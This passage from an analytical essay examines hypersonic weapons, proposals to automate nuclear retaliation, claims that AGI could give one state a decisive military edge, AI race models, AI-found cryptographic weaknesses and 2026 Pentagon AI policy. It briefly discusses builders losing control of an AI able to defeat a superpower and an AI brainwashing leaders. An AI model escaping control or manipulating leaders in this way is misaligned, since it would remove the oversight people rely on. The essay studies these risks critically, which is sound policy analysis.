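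The war in Ukraine has not tested gliders such as Avangard. Wright and Tracy class the Kinzhal as a ballistic missile that maneuvers with fins, and the Tsirkon has an engine, so neither missile's record is good evidence about Avangard.

### Normalization through use

After the interceptions, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency told Congress that hypersonic defense was feasible. Tracy calls this kind of change "normalization through use," in which people come to see a weapon they had thought extraordinary as ordinary once it has been used in war. Before a weapon's first use, people have little evidence to restrain their hopes and fears about it. Afterward, officials and analysts can compare its results with those of familiar weapons, and they begin to describe it in the same terms. This happened with poison gas in the First World War. Many people had imagined that no defense could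 stop it, but soldiers learned to protect themselves and came to regard it as one more unpleasant part of the war.

The process can also raise a weapon's reputation. In early 2023 Russia began fitting old bombs with cheap wings and satellite guidance, which let them glide about 70 kilometers. Analysts at first saw this as a sign of desperation. But the bombs were so hard to detect and intercept that they helped Russian troops advance, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025. The glide bombs arguably achieved more than Russia's more expensive hypersonic missiles while attracting less awe, as the V-1 did compared with the V-2.

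Tracy's other case is the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that Russia fired at a factory in Dnipro in November 2024. Ukrainian officials first took it for an intercontinental missile, and Putin called it hypersonic. Once analysts saw that the damage was limited, most described it as a new version of an old design.

Tracy's evidence is mainly statements by Russia's opponents, who had a reason to reassure the public. Biden played down the Kinzhal more than a year before anyone shot one down, so his remark cannot have been a response to interceptions. After the Kinzhal's failures, many commentators decided it had not been a true hypersonic missile and kept their high expectations of the next weapon, the Tsirkon.

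Tracy makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which people regarded as more exceptional after they were used. The exception covers Avangard, which carries a nuclear warhead. Intercepting a quarter or a third of them would be little comfort, and nobody can learn that Avangard is an ordinary weapon by watching it in a war.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed automating the response to an attack. They argued that Russian and Chinese weapons were causing "attack-time compression," leaving a president perhaps six minutes to decide. Under their plan, the president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the response that fitted it and order the launch. This goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, in which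 officers in a bunker still had to act.

Beatrice Heuser (2025), who teaches at the German armed forces' staff academy, makes a similar point as a warning in *Lessons from the Past, Horizons for the Future*. She fears that hypersonic missiles leave governments no time to deliberate and so push states toward automated or preemptive responses. She thinks automated retaliation might be ethically unacceptable and calls for new thinking about arms control.

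The argument from speed to automation needs five premises:

- Hypersonic missiles arrive much sooner than existing missiles.
- The country under attack gets little or no warning.
- Its leaders therefore cannot decide before the missiles land.
- A decision made after they land would come too late.
- Giving the decision to a machine is safer than the alternatives.

The flight times contradict the claim that hypersonic missiles would arrive sooner. Lowther and McGiffin's figure of six minutes is an engineer's estimate for a hypersonic cruise missile. At Mach 5, such a missile covers only about 540 kilometers in that time, so Russia would have to launch it from a ship, submarine or aircraft near the American coast. Ballistic missiles launched from submarines close to shore could already arrive about as quickly during the Cold War. Heuser calculates that an Avangard-class missile could cover 2,500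 kilometers in ten minutes, but a ballistic missile on a low path would take no longer. She also says that older intercontinental missiles took a few hours, but that was the flight time of bombers, and the missiles took about half an hour.

At least the United States and Russia would also have warning of the attack, because a glider takes off on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile and their warning satellites would see the launch. The glider's surface then heats to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius. Tracy and Wright estimate that if a glider started at 6 kilometers a second, even the older American satellites could see it for the first 19 minutes of its glide. The glide in the 8,100-kilometer example lasts 16 minutes.

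Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger argument about stealthy cruise missiles, which might reach American command centers undetected. But those missiles are slow, and the danger is that sensors will miss them, in which case even a computer that decides quickly could not respond.

Whether leaders would have time to decide depends on where the missile is launched. A 26-minute flight would leave them at most 13 minutes, based on Cold War figures for how long it takes to confirm an attack and launch missiles. Presidents have had about that long since the 1970s. A missile launched from just offshore would leave no time, as was already the case.

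A late decision is useless only if the country can no longer retaliate, and submarines at sea make that unlikely. Lowther and McGiffin list a stronger ability to strike back after an attack as one alternative, but object that it would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. Yet automated retaliation could save those lives only by deterring the attack, and forces that can survive a first strike also deter attacks.

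The two authors concede that AI's failures are "numerous" and that, while a program can master the board game Go through repeated play, nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. Their stated main concern is the shrinking time, not which solution the United States picks. O'Brien (2019) published a rebuttal, *Whither Skynet?*, within a month, and Tracy (2020), in *Setting the Record Straight on Hypersonic Weapons*, called the idea of giving an AI control of the missiles "bizarre." Exaggerated belief in a rival's weapon had led to an explicit call for delegation, but the United States transferred no authority and has since kept its commitment to human control of nuclear launches.

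### Shorter and less certain warning

Speed is a more serious problem for a warship. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) considers a group of ships that can engage missiles at 100 nautical miles (185 kilometers). A cruise missile at Mach 1 takes about ten minutes to cover that distance, and a hypersonic one at Mach 5 takes about two. A crew with two minutes has a good reason to let a computer fire its interceptors. The computer could shoot down an airliner by mistake, but that would not start a nuclear war by itself.

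Gliders can also make a nuclear warning less certain without making it much shorter. Because they fly low, the earth's curvature hides them from ground radar for longer. Scientific American calculates that a radar can detect a ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers from 3,500 kilometers away, but a glider at 40 kilometers from only about 500 kilometers away. At typical speeds, the warhead would reach the radar at least eight minutes after detection and the glider about two, so radar confirmation of a glider attack would come some six minutes later. The delay matters because radar helped officers recognize the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. It matters more for a country without warning satellites, which might have no earlier sign of the attack.

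A glider can turn, so its target may also be unclear, and several of these missiles could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Leaders might have to respond to an attack without knowing what it was aimed at or whether it was nuclear.

These are good reasons to worry, but they are also reasons not to automate. A faster computer cannot determine what kind of warhead a glider carries. If it waited for radar to confirm the satellite data, it would lose much of the time it was supposed to save. Without that confirmation, it would be acting on satellite data alone, which caused the Soviet warning system's false alarm on the night Petrov was on duty.

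## Claims that AI will be decisive and the race they feed

A country attacked with hypersonic missiles could still retaliate from submarines. Some people expect AI to let a country take even that ability away from a rival. Most of their claims concern future systems, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

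### From a cyber strike to a strategic monopoly

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) warned a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon." He was drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defenses that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike." The phrase adapts an old term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. But Mitre's strike would prevent only a retaliatory cyberattack, and the victim could still answer with missiles. He accurately called the result a first-mover advantage. In a video summary, Mitre also urged officials to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon."

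Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects the main passages. If AI begins to speed up its own development, Aschenbrenner wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive," because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. He thought the resulting military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents." For instance, robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

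*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have escaped nuclear deterrence. It might have sensors that reveal every submarine, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defense that stops whatever survives a first strike.

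| Claim | Could the rival still retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|
| Mitre's cyber strike | Yes |
| Subnuclear dominance | Yes |
| Strategic monopoly | No |
| Aschenbrenner's lead of months | No |

A state would have a decisive advantage only if its rival could no longer retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison fits only a strategic monopoly, in which the rival cannot retaliate, because the Aztecs could not strike Spain.

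### How a lead of months could grow

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in an overwhelming winner the "dominance doctrine." Under this doctrine, AI systems take over most AI research, so progress no longer depends on how fast people can think. The leading country's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, and its lead keeps growing. It uses them to invent and produce weapons that neutralize its opponents cheaply. This also requires its operators to keep control of the systems throughout.

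On this route to a decisive weapon, people would first hand research decisions to machines because human researchers were slowing the work down, much as designers of the Strategic Defense Initiative turned to computers because a commander took too long.

A simple formula shows why a few months might matter. If two countries improve at the same rate and one is ahead in time, then:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

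A three-month lead makes the leader about 19 percent more capable if AI capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. AI capability has no single unit, so these numbers are only illustrative, but Aschenbrenner's claim depends more on the speed of progress than on the length of the lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) agrees that superintelligence could be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up by running their own projects, or interfere before the leader finished.

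*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives reasons to doubt that research would turn into military power so quickly. In one essay, the political scientist James Fearon points out that turning a brilliant design into a drone swarm still takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. In another, Karl Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely.

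These delays would not necessarily close the gap. If both countries needed two years to build the same weapon, a country with a three-month lead in research would still finish three months earlier. But its rival would have those two years to notice the project, steal from it, prepare a countermeasure or attack it. The rival might also be better at manufacturing. Mitre himself told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well matters more than reaching the breakthrough first.

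### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Katzke and Futerman's other condition is that superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrents. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment, and a single survivor could destroy a city. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent:

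chance of destroying all 100 = 0.99^100 = about 37 percent

To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. The attacker also could not test the whole operation beforehand. Parnas made the same objection to trusting the software for Reagan's missile shield. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation that had never been tried and depended on thousands of uncertain steps.

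The defender would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, choosing its submarines' routes at random or moving nuclear submarines into large lakes. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defenses.

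The calculation for the launchers assumes that each one survives or fails independently of the others. A cyberattack on the command system could keep all of them from firing at once, and AI seems most likely to add something new in this kind of attack. Fearon answers that governments can isolate these systems more rigorously from outside networks. He also thinks the effect of an attack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

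He admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash a country's leaders. But he objects to a debate in which one participant can assume AGI has any power that physics allows, because no policy could protect against every such power. He calls this "AGI Calvinball," after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

Fearon makes a strong case against the claim that AI could give one country a strategic monopoly over a large nuclear power, but his argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help an early user seize territory from them, or take land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. AI might also weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent without defeating it, and the rival's efforts to restore it could be dangerous and expensive. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical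 weapons.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state tried to gain a strategic monopoly, a rival would attack before it succeeded. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence might hack the rival's training runs, sabotage its power supply or bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it expects the others to wreck any project that threatens them. To keep the standoff stable, the paper's proposals include agreed steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside them.

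The reasoning resembles the American argument for preventive war during the atomic monopoly, except that here the trailing state attacks. Katzke and Futerman use it to argue against racing. If superintelligence would let one state defeat all others, that state's rivals would have good reason to risk a limited war to stop it from being built. The leading state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, could not see the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

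Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. If the builders lost control of an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would threaten their own country. If they kept control, the few people directing it could overpower that country's democratic institutions. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma," in which each would rather hold back as long as it believes the others will too. The argument is persuasive as a reply to Aschenbrenner because it accepts his premises. Someone who thinks AI will bring only gradual advantages can reject both the case for racing and the warning against it.

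Mueller is less sure that attacks would follow. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, then copy it and put it to use faster. Sabotage may also be harder than the "relative ease" Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the American AI industry is spread across many companies and sites. Crippling it by force would take a large and obvious attack. A small covert operation would be harder to trace and therefore to deter, but it would probably do less damage.

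In July 2025, Mueller, Mitre, Zachary Burdette and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In his own essay, Mueller's main reason for this optimism is that deterrence usually works and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks when they go to war. But he thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more than what it can do. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A war could therefore still start over AI even if Fearon is right about the technology.

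### The weaknesses in cryptography

At the end of 2026 AI produced discoveries with some of the features of Mitre's cyber wonder weapon. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In its notice, the agency said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some systems now in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials said there was no immediate threat.

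Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the work, declined to publish their methods and planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

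*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had made similar but lesser progress. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article also reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

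A state that could secretly break widely used encryption could read its rivals' messages and might be able to impersonate trusted users. That would greatly help it spy and could help it prepare a cyberattack, but it would fall well short of a strategic monopoly. Fearon suggests that nuclear commanders could protect their orders with printed tables of random codes held by the sender and the receiver. If each table is truly random, kept secret and never reused, no advance in mathematics can break the code.

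The disclosure also made the discovery less valuable as a weapon, because people have begun to replace the vulnerable systems. But replacement takes time, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Changing the encryption now will not protect those messages. Newer methods are not always safe either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, although the attack affected no system in use.

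Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, so one company probably could not have kept this kind of advantage to itself for long. But both companies are American, which makes the episode much weaker evidence against a national lead. Nobody outside China knows whether a Chinese laboratory has found the same weaknesses. Because of the public warning, every laboratory now knows there are weaknesses to find, much as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work.

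### How long does an AI lead last?

In their 2025 essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expected the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They thought export controls would not stop China from roughly catching up, because Chinese models such as DeepSeek's already competed well with Western ones on key benchmark tests.

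In a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic had told investors the opposite, predicting that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Those cycles have only begun, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

Benchmark scores for released models cannot show how far apart the strongest models are, because companies keep some of them private. A rough correction would be:

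real gap = published gap + time the leader holds its models back − time the follower does

If American companies used their best models internally for six months before release, and a Chinese company released its own after one month, a three-month gap between releases would mean a real gap of eight months. These numbers are invented, but the difference matters because unreleased models found the weaknesses in cryptography.

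A small gap among released models therefore shows only that no country has a monopoly on what those models can do. One country could still have a much larger lead in secret, and the gap is weak evidence of which armed forces use AI better. It also cannot refute Aschenbrenner, who was writing about a lead of months during a period of much faster progress.

Secrecy might make future leads last longer. Some developers catch up partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese companies that do this in breach of their terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A rival cannot distill a model it cannot access, but it can still try to steal it. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage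 would make any lead short-lived.

Vaynman and Volpe also expected breakthroughs to remain fairly visible, because companies have commercial reasons to publicize them. The discoveries in cryptography are evidence against this. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had discussed the progress since the summer, and it stayed secret for months.

### The race to the precipice

People can race for a decisive advantage whether or not it exists. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum called *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so:

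score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

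Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway riskier, which costs it 1/*n* for each unit of safety. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

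*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. When there are two teams and *μ* and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

Both teams would have done better with full precautions. Each would then have had an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5 on average. But if one team stays at full safety, the other does best by cutting its safety level to about 0.82. It then wins two times in three, and its average payoff rises to 0.54. The first team has to cut its safety too, and both keep cutting until each has an average payoff of 0.25.

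The table gives the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and amounts of information, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

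More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own victory riskier. But more teams can lower the risk when skill counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five.

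Information raises the risk because it helps teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak will take more chances because it cannot win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by cutting further. Its safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a small margin takes fewer precautions. If this is right, a narrow gap between the leading developers makes monopoly less of a worry but safety more of one.

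Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection from RAND and Perry World House, reaches a different conclusion about the effect of information. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could make the world more stable, because the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress. The two arguments concern different disasters, since knowing a rival's true position could prevent a war caused by misjudgment and still encourage a company to skip a safety test.

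### What the result depends on

The result depends mainly on enmity (*e*). If the teams did not care who won, they would all choose full safety. With two equally ignorant teams and *μ* = 1, there is no risk until *e* rises above 0.5. A government that expects AI to bring modest advantages has a low *e*, because coming second would do it little harm. If it comes to believe that the winner will dominate everyone else, its *e* approaches 1, even if it does not hate its rival.

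The belief has this effect even if it is false. Suppose coming second would really be tolerable (*e* = 0.5), but both teams are convinced it would be as bad as a disaster. They will then accept a 50 percent chance of disaster in a race they could have run safely.

Some people in Washington talk as if winning the AI race would be decisive. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

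Armstrong and colleagues assumed a very simple race, so their percentages are not forecasts. The race takes place all at once, every team has the same enmity toward every other, and nobody can drop out or sign an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. A company that expected others to bear most of the damage would take more risks.

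Later work changes some of these assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes players who see coming second as infinitely bad, and they race however large the possible catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race shortens the period AI spends at each level of capability, which gives researchers less time to learn how to make systems of that level safe.

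*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. It examines a proposal Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in September 2026 to slow the development of AI capabilities while safety research catches up. When the risk of catastrophe is neither very low nor very high, both racing and slowing down can be stable, because each company does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure. Faster progress in safety research makes slowing down more attractive, but it is not enough by itself to keep two companies from racing if each expects the other to race.

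Beliefs about what a country would gain by winning the AI race may be easier to change than the technology. Mueller advises a country that is ahead to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, since exaggeration could frighten a rival into attacking. But he doubts that the US government could do much to calm expectations, because companies are heard far more and have a strong reason to raise expectations when they seek investors.

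## What armed forces have handed to AI by late 2026

Mueller advised the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential, but in 2026 the US government did the opposite. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" in a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary.

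Despite leaders' high expectations of AI, most of the changes of 2026 shifted authority between groups of people instead of letting AI decide when to shoot. Authority usually moved from people who could slow a program down to people who wanted it to go faster. The clearest transfer to machines took place in the war in Ukraine, mainly because of radio jamming.

| Decision | Previous holder | New holder | Stated reason |
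|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an internal Pentagon rule may delay an AI project | The offices that set the rule | A board that can waive it | Speed |
| Which lawful military uses a company's AI may serve | The company and the Pentagon, by contract | The Pentagon | Troops must be able to rely on their tools |
| How to develop and organize drone forces | Each military service | A single command, planned for 2027 | Numbers, cost and slow purchasing |
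| How to steer a drone in its last seconds | The operator | Software on the drone | Lost communications |
| Whether to begin an attack | A person | Still a person, though American doctrine reportedly foresees a change | Speed and fear of rivals |

### The January strategy

Hegseth described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins." He told officials to treat the time it takes to update a system and the rate at which troops adopt it as "decisive variables." He expected the advantage to come from adopting AI faster than anyone else, and did not name a weapon that would win a war. His view is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument about a lead of months than to the belief in the V-2.

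He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its operators intend, though Hegseth may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. He gave no estimate of either risk.

The strategy gives the Pentagon's AI office a target of fielding the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This will be a "primary procurement criterion," so companies that deliver quickly will have an advantage in winning contracts. The target addresses a problem, since a military that takes two years to approve a model will always be using an obsolete one. But a new version can behave differently from the last, so testers can't assume their earlier results still hold, and 30 days leaves them little time to repeat the tests.

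A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible obstacles includes contracting and hiring, where delay is mostly a nuisance, but also testing and certification, which exist to find faults. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war."

Seven projects are supposed to set the pace. One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution." (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." The first demonstrations by military users were due by July 9, 2026. Project leaders report progress to senior officials rather than to the public, so outsiders can't easily check whether they met the deadline.

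The most widely used project is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon reported more than 1.3 million users within five months of the launch, out of about three million people the strategy is meant to reach. These users had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The numbers measure adoption, and much of the use is presumably office work.

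Commanders have a financial reason to adopt AI even where it does not help them. Hegseth ordered a funding review for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, and future funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and effect on missions. Program managers in earlier decades protected their budgets by exaggerating what their weapons could do, and units now have a similar reason to report that their AI is useful.

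### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is older than this strategy. Officials issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The summary attached to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists two requirements besides human judgment: developers must test the weapons, and people must be able to intervene if one starts to behave in unintended ways.

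A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the pre-2023 version as setting a high procedural and technical bar but banning nothing. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

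In 2026 a Pentagon official described the policy more strictly than that, telling the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Yet the directive explains how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets once activated. If the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, the statement is true but much less reassuring than it sounds, because the weapon could still choose its own target.

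Nobody outside the government can count the weapons that have gone through the Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons.

The directive is also a policy rather than a law, so the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements" seems to cover it. There is no public evidence that the board has waived it. The directive itself already lets the deputy secretary waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

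### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

Trump's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. NSPM-11 orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers.

It also orders them to develop standard testing methods and keeps commanders responsible for how their units use AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum leaves most of the details to later documents, so its text alone can't show whether this criticism is right.

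One of those documents was a new version of Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth had 90 days to issue. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version appears to be still in force. But Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by the same date, so some of the rules may have changed in secret.

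The Pentagon has revised its doctrine on choosing targets. It approved the new edition in April without announcing it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post based on a Bloomberg report. The post appears to exaggerate when it claims that commanders have already gone from initiating strikes to supervising strikes that AI initiates. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency that summarized Western reporting on the same document, wrote that people initiate actions under the current rules. The new doctrine describes a possible future move to systems in which AI would initiate actions under human control.

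The stated reasons are the speed of future wars and the success of America's rivals in AI. Neither account is an ideal source, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint doctrine changed. The Air Force's matching document also adds requirements to reduce harm to civilians, so the revision did more than loosen controls.

Some of the work that armed forces have handed to AI does not involve weapons. In October the Pentagon began a pilot program that uses AI to manage secret information. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the official reason is that outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents endanger the department's mission. A mistake could expose a secret or hide a document that the public should see, but it would not kill anyone directly.

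### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, fell out over who could limit Claude's military uses. In his strategy, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without human oversight, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do.

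The Pentagon held that the government decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto it. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for products that an adversary might sabotage. The company challenged the designation in court, leading to what a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ called a "messy legal battle."

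The Pentagon has a good argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say in a company's terms of service. Commanders also need to know that their software will keep working during an operation. But a contract that allows any lawful use is only as restrictive as the law. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain. Removing Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would therefore leave those limits to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change by itself.

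NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would probably not have to buy AI on the company's terms.

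Meanwhile the Pentagon expanded its group of suppliers to eight. In a statement quoted by Fudan University, officials said that using several suppliers would prevent dependence on any one of them. It also weakens each company's bargaining position, because a refusal matters less when competitors will accept the same work.

The Pentagon has become more dependent on AI overall. In March the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave stable funding to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps link sensors to weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already used it. American forces reportedly used a version of Maven that included Claude to choose targets in Iran.

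### The Autonomous Warfare Command

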